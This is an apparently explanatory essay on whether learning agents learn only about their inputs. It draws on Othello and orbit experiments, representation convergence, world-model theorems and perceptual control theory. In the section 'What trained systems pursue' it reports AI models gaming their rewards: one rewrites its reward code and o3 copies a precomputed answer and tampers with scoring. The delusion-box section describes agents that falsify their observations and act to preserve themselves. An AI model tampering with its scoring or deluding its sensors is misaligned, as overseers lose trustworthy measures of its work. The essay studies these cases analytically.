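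A probe's success is weak evidence by itself. The list of moves determines the board completely, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board from the moves even if the network had not. Nanda and colleagues reduced this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They showed that a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activities, succeeds when trained to label squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a network with a single layer, which may mean that a simple tally of the moves reveals much of the board.

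Interventions provide better evidence. Li and colleagues changed the network's activity partway through its computation until the probe decoded a different board, such as one with a disc flipped. When the computation continued, the network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This happened even though some of the altered boards could not arise in any legal game. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that the internal board plays a causal role in the predictions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found that they had learned very similar features of the board.

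Here a network did learn about the source of its data. The program that generated the training games kept track of a board to choose legal moves, and the network reconstructed that board from the moves alone. But Othello is an easy case, because the list of moves fully determines the board. A defender of step 4 can still call the internal board a convenient summary of past inputs for predicting further ones, as the robot's prediction about its gauge was, and the experiment doesn't rule that out. The experiment does show that a network trained to predict moves can learn more than superficial patterns, such as which square often follows which.

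### Enough of the board to get by

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether such networks rely on the board when they learn something new. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to every position of the discs, and trained the network further on a small number of labelled games. If the network generalises by board, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position by different moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 after learning to predict moves, and an identical network without that training scored 0.71. With that training, another type, Mamba, rose from 0.30 to 0.68, but all five types they tested became worse at giving different answers for different boards.

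Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by which moves were legal next. In a simpler game, a counter moves left or right along a line of five positions, or stays put, and it can't leave the line. All three moves are legal from positions 2, 3 and 4, so a network doesn't need to distinguish these positions to predict which moves are legal next. They found this grouping in both this game and Othello. When they trained networks to draw the Othello board, the drawings often had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right moves.

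This result fits the strong claim better, since the networks favoured a distinction that shows up directly in the next input. It doesn't contradict the intervention results, because a network can use a board to choose its next move without relying on it when it learns a new task. The result may also be partly due to the design of a transformer, which can go back over the whole list of moves at every step and recompute what it needs. An agent that kept only a running summary would need to distinguish positions 2 and 4, because they lead to different legal moves later.

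### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tried a case from the history of science. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which predicts their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the mass *M* of the sun, the mass *m* of the planet and the distance *r* between them:

$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}$$

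Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in new positions. They then trained it further to predict forces, but it predicted them poorly. To find the force law implied by its predictions, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance. When the program was applied to the predictions of a comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses, it recovered Newton's law every time.

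Part of this test was nearly impossible. The planet's mass cancels out of its acceleration, since *F*/*m* = *GM*/*r*², and the simulation leaves out the pull of the planets on one another. A heavy planet and a light one that start from the same place at the same velocity therefore follow almost the same path, so positions alone give the network very little information about which is heavier. That explains why the network might get *m* wrong, but not why it would produce formulas without *r*.

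Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also kept the mass of the sun fixed and left out the mass of the planet. Then they varied how many past positions the network could use, and checked how well a linear probe could recover different quantities:

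| Past positions available | Forces | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | *R*² about 0.999 | *R*² about 0.9 |
| 100 | *R*² about 0.9 | *R*² about 0.998 |

*R*² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. The network with a short memory seems to compute forces, as Newton did, while the one with a long memory seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. The long memory also gave better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise.

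The figure of 0.999 for forces may be less impressive than it looks. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is roughly

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

where **a** is the acceleration, which equals the force in this set-up. A probe that can read the last two positions and the network's prediction can therefore get close to the force by addition and subtraction. Almost any accurate predictor with a memory of two positions might pass the test, whether or not it computes forces in any further sense.

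The orbit experiments give mixed evidence about step 4. The transformer that followed five different laws seems to have learned regularities that held only in particular parts of its data. Liu and colleagues' long-memory network didn't find Newton's law either, but the ellipse it used instead, with the sun at one focus, describes a planet's path through space rather than a pattern in symbols. Newton's law covers more, since it would still apply if there were a second star. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network needs a mechanism of this kind to predict situations very unlike its training data.

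### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

Researchers can check a network trained on Othello or orbits against known rules, but they have no comparable rules for photographs and ordinary text. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested comparing the representations that different networks learn. Their *Platonic representation hypothesis* holds that models converge on a shared statistical representation of reality as they become more capable. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues treat pictures and texts as projections of a single underlying world, so a network trained on either may end up with a similar representation of it.

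One way to measure agreement between two networks is to compare neighbours. With 1,000 captioned photographs, for example, researchers can list the ten others that an image network represents as most similar to each photograph, and the ten others that a language model represents as most similar to its caption. If three items appear on both lists, the overlap is 30 per cent, whereas chance would give about 1 per cent. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items, including distances between those far apart. Huh and colleagues found that agreement rises as models become more capable.

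Gröger and colleagues challenged part of this evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers give 144 chances of a good match, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so deeper networks can appear more alike by chance. Wider layers also raise the scores. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which items were paired and measuring the scores that arose by chance. The trend in the global measures largely disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, which they regard as refining Huh's idea rather than refuting it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that, even among neighbours, models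 match on which items are close but not on how close they are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) criticise the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showing that applying it to the best match over all layers can itself remove the global trend. They consider global convergence an open question, but they also point out that Huh's evidence came from neighbour overlap, a much weaker kind of agreement than the hypothesis describes. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines the question in networks that predict the effects of actions.

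If the agreement about neighbours is real, Reichenbach's observer in the cube would infer a common cause. The inference is reasonable here, since an image network and a language model have quite different inputs, but the common cause is harder to identify. People who photograph cows tend to find them in fields, and people who write captions tend to mention the field. Two networks that both treated grass as a sign of a cow would therefore agree closely. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that convergence alone doesn't determine what a representation is about, and that some of the agreement may reflect spurious correlations. It suggests studying how networks use their representations in tasks, as the Othello interventions did. Convergence is some evidence that networks learn about a shared source, but that source includes the habits of the people who make the data.

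### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never been on land and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one speaker will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place.

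The octopus handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, vague praise is enough. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to build a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail because it has no idea what bears and sticks are. They define meaning as a relation between language and something outside language, such as what a speaker is trying to bring about, and the octopus has only ever had access to the language.

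Bender and Koller's conclusion combines a claim about structure and a claim about reference. The claim about structure is that messages alone can't reveal how things on the islands behave. Othello is a small counterexample, since the network received only the names of squares. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to somebody outside your window who calls out legal moves for a game you are playing indoors. If you then found seeds outside, laid out in a grid that matched your board, you would naturally conclude that the caller had been keeping track of the game. Current language models can also give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but they learn from vast numbers of texts by people who have met or read about bears, whereas the islanders may never have mentioned them. The models' success shows how much text can convey, but it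 doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about an octopus that has only two people's messages to learn from.

The claim about reference is harder to test. The octopus might know everything about how "coconut" relates to "rope" and "throw" and still, on their view, not know that the word stands for coconuts. This is a version of Newman's objection to structural realism. The objection could be answered for the simulated rat because its own commands cancelled changes in its surroundings, but the octopus can do nothing until it cuts the cable. A philosopher who thinks content depends on causes and functions might say that the octopus's state is about coconuts, since coconuts caused the messages that shaped it. The two sides could agree about everything the octopus can predict and still disagree about whether its state is about coconuts. Many current models also receive pictures, or run programs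 and get the results back, so the original argument no longer fully applies to them.

### What capable agents must know

The experiments so far concern what particular networks happened to learn. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities *P*, each the chance that a given action in one state leads to some other state.

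Their proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose opening the valve of a low tank fills it 70 per cent of the time. Someone offers a robot a choice between two goals for its next 100 attempts: the tank fills at most *k* times, or it fills more than *k* times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. A robot that is good at achieving goals will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 50 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 90, and it will switch when *k* is close to 70. Someone who repeats this for other states and actions can reconstruct the environment without looking inside the robot.

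Let *n* be the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. Then the error of the reconstructed probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals with 101 subgoals and 0.007 for goals with 10,001. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered an accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

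The theorem's most important assumption for the dispute about inputs is that the agent observes the full state of its environment. The states are therefore the agent's inputs, and the model it must learn describes how those inputs follow from earlier inputs and actions. A defender of the strong claim can accept all of this. Richens and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and say it is unclear what an agent with partial observations would have to learn about latent variables.

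Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that don't observe the state, including agents that act partly at random. The extended theorem holds even if every state produces the same observation. Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and explains that it depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states of the world. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has done so.

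Suppose a robot's gauge always reads 10, whatever happens to the water. Its valve might fill the tank on nine attempts in ten or on only two in ten. If the robot must choose between "the tank fills more than ten times in the next 20 attempts" and "it fills ten times or fewer", the right choice depends on the valve, and the robot can't learn from that gauge which valve it has, however much experience it gets. The theorem implies that a robot that reliably chooses correctly must have this information, but not that it could have learned it. In this case, a designer would have had to build it in. Cifuentes also considers goals stated in terms of observations. An agent with such goals can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a robot that only has to produce readings of 10 will succeed with either valve.

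## Wanting things that may never reach the sensors

Whether a robot needs to know how well its valve works depends on whether its goal is a full tank or a reading of 10. According to step 5, no learner needs to learn about anything except its inputs, so defenders of that step have to explain away goals like keeping a tank full. They can say that every goal is really about inputs, because nothing else can affect the agent. Some AI agents are designed to have goals about their inputs, and one school of psychology attributes such goals to all animals.

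### A leak and a magnet

Suppose the gauge reads 4 and the robot has time for one job. Its past readings suggest an 80 per cent chance that the water has drained to 4 through a hole in the tank's side, and a 20 per cent chance that the tank is full, at 10, but the float has jammed at 4. The robot can patch the hole and refill the tank, which won't free a jammed float, or it can use its magnet to hold the float at the top, which won't stop a leak.

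| Job | Expected reading | Expected water level |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the tank | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 |
| Hold the float up | 10 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 |

A robot that wants high readings will use the magnet. A robot that wants water will patch the tank, even though it expects a lower reading as a result. Apart from what they want, the two robots are identical, and each chooses its action *a* by the same rule:

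$$a^{*}(h) = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, U(s,a)$$

Here *h* is the history of readings and actions, *s* is a possible state of the tank and gauge, and *U*(*s*, *a*) is what the robot would get from action *a* in state *s*, measured either as a reading or as a water level. The robot that wants water can't compare its model with the water itself (step 2). It bases its actions only on its inputs, but it still prefers the repair.

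Because this robot's choices depend only on *h*, we could describe its goal as a score for histories and get the same choices. A history in which it reads 4 and patches the tank would score 10, and one in which it reads 4 and uses the magnet would score 5.2. But we could work out these scores only by first deciding that water mattered and then using the robot's model. A given history also gets the same score whether the tank is sound or is dry with a deceptive circuit, so the score reflects what the robot should expect but not whether it got what it wanted.

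### Behaviour as the control of perception

The best case for input-based goals in animals comes from perceptual control theory, which William Powers adapted from the engineering of thermostats and similar devices. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argues that psychologists misunderstood these devices by looking at them from the owner's point of view. The owner of a thermostat wants a warm room, but the thermostat acts to keep the signal from its own sensor at a set value, the *reference signal*. An animal's reference signal comes from inside the animal, and Powers says another name for it is "purpose". He concludes that animals can organise their behaviour only around how it affects their inputs, because those inputs contain every consequence that could matter to them.

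Some arithmetic shows why he has a point. Suppose a simple controller tries to hold the tank at a reference level *r*. It pushes the water up in proportion to the gap between *r* and the reading *p*, with a strength of *k*. The household's use lowers the water by *u*, and the gauge reads too high by *e*. The reading then settles at

$$p = \frac{kr - u + e}{1 + k}$$

and the true level is *p* − *e*. With *r* = 8 and *k* = 99, both are 7.92 when nothing interferes. If the household's use lowers the water by 2, the controller makes up nearly all the loss, and both settle at 7.90. If the gauge reads 2 too high, the reading settles at 7.94 but the water drops to 5.94. The controller protects its input, and the water benefits only as long as the gauge is accurate. Powers therefore advises designers to make sure that the input depends strictly on what the user wants, and to protect it from everything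 else.

Some of Powers's examples are harder to fit to his conclusion. A ship's helmsman may hold the compass several degrees east of the intended course because he remembers that magnetic north lies to the west of true north. It would be odd to say he wants that compass reading for its own sake. Powers can answer that control systems form a hierarchy, in which a higher system controls a more complex perception, such as the ship's true course, by setting the reference for a lower one. But the higher "input" is then a conclusion the helmsman has drawn about the ship from the compass and his memory. Anyone who thinks people have goals about the world would accept that they pursue those goals through such conclusions.

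Supporters of the theory disagree about what an organism controls. Richards and von Glasersfeld (1979), in *The Control of Perception and the Construction of Reality*, say that an organism has no cognitive access to its environment. They criticise Powers for suggesting that we might learn from physics what we are really doing to the external world, since physics is another product of the brain. Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, compares the controlled quantity to a proximal stimulus. But Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, describes the perceptual signal as an analog of a variable in the environment. In his example, Romeo controls his distance from Juliet, scaling walls when necessary. *Control blindness* similarly says that the signal can represent the temperature of a shower.

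*When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) describes a control system both as a device that holds some property of its environment near a set value and as one that keeps its perceptual input equal to a reference. The two descriptions agree while the sensor works. When it fails, we can use the equations to work out where the reading and the property itself will settle, but not which of them the system was trying to control. For a thermostat, there may be no answer apart from what its owner wants. People's behaviour, though, often shows which one they care about. A dieter who finds out that the bathroom scales read three kilos too low will usually correct them, although this moves the reading further from the target.

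### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, we want to be a certain sort of person, and we don't want to be limited to a man-made reality. If he was right, people want something besides good inputs, because the machine's inputs would be better than the ones they have.

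People's refusal to enter the machine doesn't show exactly what else they want. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts agents by whether they value states of the environment, observations, their own internal states or their own actions, and allows for mixtures. It treats people who would enter the machine as valuing observations. Nozick's wish to do things could be a goal about actions, and his wish to be a certain sort of person could be partly a goal about internal states. Someone who refuses because their children would miss them has a goal about the environment.

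When Dan Weijers (2014) asked students whether they would plug into Nozick's experience machine, 84 per cent refused. Felipe De Brigard (2010) had reversed the story, telling students that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and asking whether they wanted to leave. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 per cent chose to stay, compared with 46 per cent of those told nothing about their real lives and 50 per cent of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Much of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be a preference for the life one already has. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that improves people's experiences without cutting them off from the world, and acceptance rose from under a third to just over half.

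These results weaken the argument that everybody values contact with reality for its own sake. They are also hard to explain if people care only about experience, since about half of De Brigard's students were willing to leave a familiar life for one they knew nothing about. Some may have been curious, or may not have trusted the machine. Step 5, the premise that all goals concern inputs, covers all learners, so a few people who refuse for the sake of their children would be enough to refute it.

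### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave AI agents something like an experience machine. (Ring later defended the predictive knowledge hypothesis.) Their "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent's sensors and runs any program *d* that the agent sends it, so the agent receives *d*(*o*) instead of the true observation *o*. The agents are idealised learners with unlimited computing power, and they have already explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists.

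| Agent | What it tries to maximise | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward that arrives as part of each observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching, as soon as possible, a goal defined on its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
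| Knowledge-seeking | Information that rules out possible environments | Not consistently, since the box hides the complex environment it wants to learn about |

The reinforcement-learning agent's decision depends on *P*, the probability it gives to the existence of the box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent tries to use the box, it can expect at least *P* per step, because it gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if not. Suppose it would otherwise average *r̄* in a world with a box. Without using the box it can expect at most *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Trying the box is therefore certain to be better once

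$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

For an agent that averages 0.5 without the box, this is a probability of two thirds. The goal-seeking agent may need a much lower probability. Each step of delay halves the value of its goal, so if honest work takes ten steps and a fake success takes four, it will use the box once *P* exceeds 2⁻⁶, or about 1.6 per cent.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" because some lack rigorous proofs. They conclude that the three agents that use the box have no inherent interest in their environment. If all agents were like these, defenders of step 5 would be right that nothing beyond the boundary matters for its own sake.

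The agents might still need to learn about it. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's own program. A reinforcement-learning agent that has set its reward to the maximum could then lose that reward, and under certain conditions the optimal agent acts exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. It has to find out what might damage its program or interfere with the box. It can do this because it needs to falsify only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, since watching for danger means receiving observations that it may fail to predict.

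### Goals defined on a model

Bill Hibbard noticed that he cared about his dogs even when he couldn't see or hear them. He inferred from his model of the house that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he didn't want to be deceived about that. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes building AI agents the same way. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then calculates utility from the states of that model.

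In one of his examples, the environment has three on-off variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. The agent observes *s* and *v* but not *r*, and it earns a point whenever its action matches *r*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, *v* takes the previous value of *r*, and *s* follows from the other two by a rule that fails at random one time in a hundred. The agent can also replace both of its observations with any values it chooses.

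While the agent watches, it can always work out *r* from what *s* was a moment ago. If it replaces its observations, it has to rely on the rule, and the random failures build up. After 70 steps it would be right only about 72 per cent of the time, and after a few hundred it would be guessing. Hibbard proves that, in this case, an agent that has learned the model will leave its observations alone. In his other example, the agent scores 87.5 per cent if it watches and 50 per cent if it deludes itself.

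An agent that chooses plans by their estimated utility need not want to corrupt the estimate, because it uses its present model to judge what each plan would bring about. If the robot with the leaking tank considers erasing its memory of the leak, it will predict that it would wrongly believe the tank is full, and the plan will score badly on water. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about a box that issues rewards. An agent that wants high output from the box has a motive to tamper with it, but if the box itself evaluates the expected outcomes of plans, it will give a low score to plans for tampering.

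Hibbard's approach has limits, some of which he points out himself. He shows that it works in two examples but does not show that it works for a broad class of agents. An agent that has completely learned a deterministic world no longer needs observations, so it has no reason to protect them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) agrees that an agent whose utility depends on the state behind its observations has no incentive to delude itself directly, though Hibbard told its authors that his functions were different in spirit from theirs. The paper then considers agents that are still learning what to value. Such agents may shift the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

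### When the thing wanted drops out of the model

A goal defined on a model may stop making sense when the agent replaces the model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. The paper's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so it has to translate its goal before it can make any plans.

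An agent whose goal concerns only its percepts avoids the problem, since the set of possible percepts stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc still rejects such goals, because people who build agents care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

He suggests translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. A program searches for translations in both directions that make each model as good as possible at predicting the other's movements and observations. The best result matches the two right-hand ends with near certainty, and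 matches the middle of the new corridor to each of the old one's two middle positions with a probability of about a half. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

The method may preserve the wrong thing, although the example is encouraging. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. A robot's old model might have two states, "full tank" and "low tank". An engineer then replaces it with an accurate model in which the tank is always dry and a number in the circuit is either high or low. If the two models have the same structure, the method will match "full tank" to "high number", and the robot will go on working to keep the number high even though its new model represents the tank as dry. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and hopes that others will find better ones.

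### Pointing at what somebody wants

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people already have goals about things they may never sense. People mostly value *latent variables* in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. Wentworth wants strangers he will never meet to actually be happy, whatever he believes. But he can also care about the happiness of ghosts, and if there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what would satisfy him or what an AI that wanted to help should do.

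The *pointers problem* is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in somebody's model, and to say what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks some variables do correspond to something. For example, trees share a pattern that even an alien with a very different model could recognise, because examining one tree helps to predict others.

This doesn't support step 5. A variable in a person's model is inside their head, but a wish for a stranger's happiness is about the stranger, not the variable. The ghost example shows only that such a wish can fail to be about anything.

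Having a goal about the world is therefore fairly easy. A robot has one if the variable that guides its choices tracks the water, and it never has to translate that variable into anyone else's terms. An engineer who wants to give the robot this goal has more to do, because the robot can't learn from its inputs which of the hidden causes in its model people call the water level. Hibbard proposes giving the robot a description to match to something in its model, but admits that the description may match nothing.

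Examples of what people want don't remove the difficulty. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want to keep mass graves out of the news. Even perfect knowledge of how people judge such pictures would not be enough. The follow-up *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* explains that an AI could then search for options that look good to people but aren't.

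People can't simply write their values down, either. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an organism's values come from many selection mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. These values are mostly implicit, and the paper concludes that no single utility function can capture them. This may not hold for every goal, since "keep the tank full" is easy to write down, but it helps explain how people can act on values they can't state.

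### What trained systems pursue

The delusion box raises the question of whether real AI systems, once trained, pursue the signal or what the signal is supposed to measure. Some do interfere with the signal. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, at first through flattery. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, and it rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that when OpenAI's o3 was asked to speed up a program, it copied an answer that the scoring program had already worked out and interfered with the scoring program's timing.

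Unlike the robot with the magnet, language models trained by reinforcement usually don't see their reward. Ring and Orseau's agent receives its reward as an observation, whereas a language model's training program uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, so the score lies outside the model's inputs. If a model tampers with the scoring code to raise its score, it is pursuing a state of affairs in the world, though not the one its developers intended.

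The model may also have no such aim. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, so a model could acquire a habit of editing test files without representing the score. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change what editing the files achieves. If it no longer raised the score, finding another way to raise the score would be evidence of a goal about it, while continuing to edit the files would suggest a habit.

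### When a goal calls for learning

An agent with a goal about the world usually needs to learn about the world, but only about the parts that affect what it should do. The robot with the leaking tank doesn't need to find out whether its float has jammed, because patching gives at least as much water either way. If patching a sound tank could crack it, the robot would need to know. Wentworth cares about strangers his actions won't affect, but this gives him no practical reason to learn how they are.

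An agent with goals about its inputs also has to learn. *Learning better control* describes learning in perceptual control theory as changing either what a system perceives or what its actions do to the outer world, so that the two match. The robot that wants high readings has to learn that magnets attract floats, and that its owner removes magnets when the taps run dry. It doesn't need facts about the water that would never affect a reading, such as whether the water is fit to drink. A robot whose job is to supply drinking water needs those facts even if it has no sensor for them.

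## Seeking new inputs and building new sensors

The robot that supplies drinking water may know that its gauge can't show whether the water is safe. Suppose the age of the pipes suggests a 10 per cent chance of contamination. The robot can serve the water untreated or boil it first, which makes it safe but uses a lot of electricity.

| Action | Payoff if the water is clean | Payoff if it is contaminated | Expected payoff |
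|---|---|---|---|
| Serve it untreated | 10 | −40 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 |
| Boil it first | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The robot should boil the water, given what it knows now. Another gauge reading won't change that, because the water's level has nothing to do with its purity.

### What an observation is worth

The *value of information* is the expected payoff when choosing after an observation, minus the expected payoff when choosing now:

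$$V = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,U(s,a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,a)$$

Here *o* is a possible result of the observation, *s* is a state of the water, and *U*(*s*, *a*) is the payoff from action *a* in that state. With a perfect test, the robot would serve the water untreated nine times in ten and boil it the rest of the time, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The test is therefore worth 3.6. A free observation can't have a negative value, since the robot could ignore it, and its value is zero if no result would change the robot's choice.

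The robot can do this calculation for a sensor it doesn't have. Suppose a purity sensor would detect contamination four times in five and never give a false alarm. The robot would then serve clean water 90 per cent of the time, serve contaminated water 2 per cent of the time and boil the water the other 8 per cent:

$$0.90 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 40 + 0.08 \times 6 = 8.68$$

The sensor is worth 2.68, so the robot should install it if it costs less than that. The calculation uses only the robot's present beliefs about the water and about how the sensor would respond to it. The robot therefore has reason to learn about purity before it receives any signal about purity, which would be impossible if step 5 were true.

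The result depends on the robot having a goal about the water, not just about its readings, and on its model including contamination. If the model leaves contamination out, the robot will calculate that the sensor is worthless, even as its owner falls ill, and will see no reason to look for information it needs to do its job.

### Getting a new kind of input

The essayist Rao distinguishes "interior intelligence", skill at processing information (such as reading a book well), from "boundary intelligence", skill at choosing what to let in (such as which book to read). Rao thinks choosing matters far more once a person can process information reasonably well. He offers no measurements, but Cariani (1998) gives one reason he could be right. If a designer leaves out features a machine needs for a task, no amount of computation on the remaining features will make up for them.

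Cariani describes several ways for a machine or an animal to change what it can sense. It can act on an object and see what happens, as a small child does by poking things. The robot could test for a jammed float this way, by opening the valve and checking whether the reading rises. It can also put a device between its senses and the world. A Geiger counter, for example, turns radiation, which people can't perceive, into audible clicks. Finally, it can grow a new sensor. The immune system constantly makes antibodies with small random variations, and it makes more of those that bind well to foreign molecules.

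Machines that build their own sensors are very rare. In 1998, Cariani knew of only one, which the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask had made in the 1950s.

### Pask's ear

Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a limited supply of current. Threads of iron grew between the electrodes where the most current flowed. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it carried more current and kept growing, while threads that carried no current dissolved. Since the supply was limited, the threads competed for it. Vibration, temperature, acidity and magnetic fields also affected their growth.

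*Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) retells a story from Pask's friend Stafford Beer. One night in 1956 or 1957, the two men cut some of the threads growing in Pask's dish and watched them grow back. Pask then wondered what would happen if responding to sound became "a survival requirement" for the threads. They lowered a microphone from a window into Baker Street to pick up the early traffic, and rewarded the dish with extra current when it responded. Pask soon announced that it was growing an ear.

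At a conference in 1959, Pask reported that such a device could tell a tone of about 50 cycles per second from one of about 100 after roughly half a day of training. *The Natural History of Networks* (Pask, 1960) describes the ear as a gap in the threads, with fibrils inside it that resonated with the sound. Pask also said he had made a magnetic receptor. The evidence is thin, because Pask told his audience he could offer only a "qualitative assertion", and Beer, who published his memories in 2001, couldn't remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish.

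If the reports are accurate, threads grew in many directions, and the ones that responded to sound survived because they received more current, forming the ear. Cariani concludes that the device found its own "relevance criteria", meaning that it determined which features of the world mattered for the task. He calls this a degree of *epistemic autonomy*, because the designer doesn't have to foresee what information the machine will need.

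This autonomy extended to the shape of the ear, but Pask and Beer decided that the dish should respond to sound, and they controlled the current. Pask explained that the machine got more reward if it built a structure that acted as a sense organ. The threads could be said to need hearing, since they depended on current to survive, but only because Pask and Beer had made the current depend on it. Nothing in the dish represented sound as something to find out about.

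### A circuit that picked up radio

About 40 years later, the engineer Paul Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He wanted it to run at 25,000 cycles per second without capacitors, which normally provide the timing. A grid of programmable switches could connect his ten transistors in a huge number of ways. A computer program tested a population of circuits on this hardware, scored each one, and combined and altered the best to produce the next generation.

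Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), give the score for any circuit whose frequency *f* was above 60 cycles per second as

$$\text{score} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big)$$

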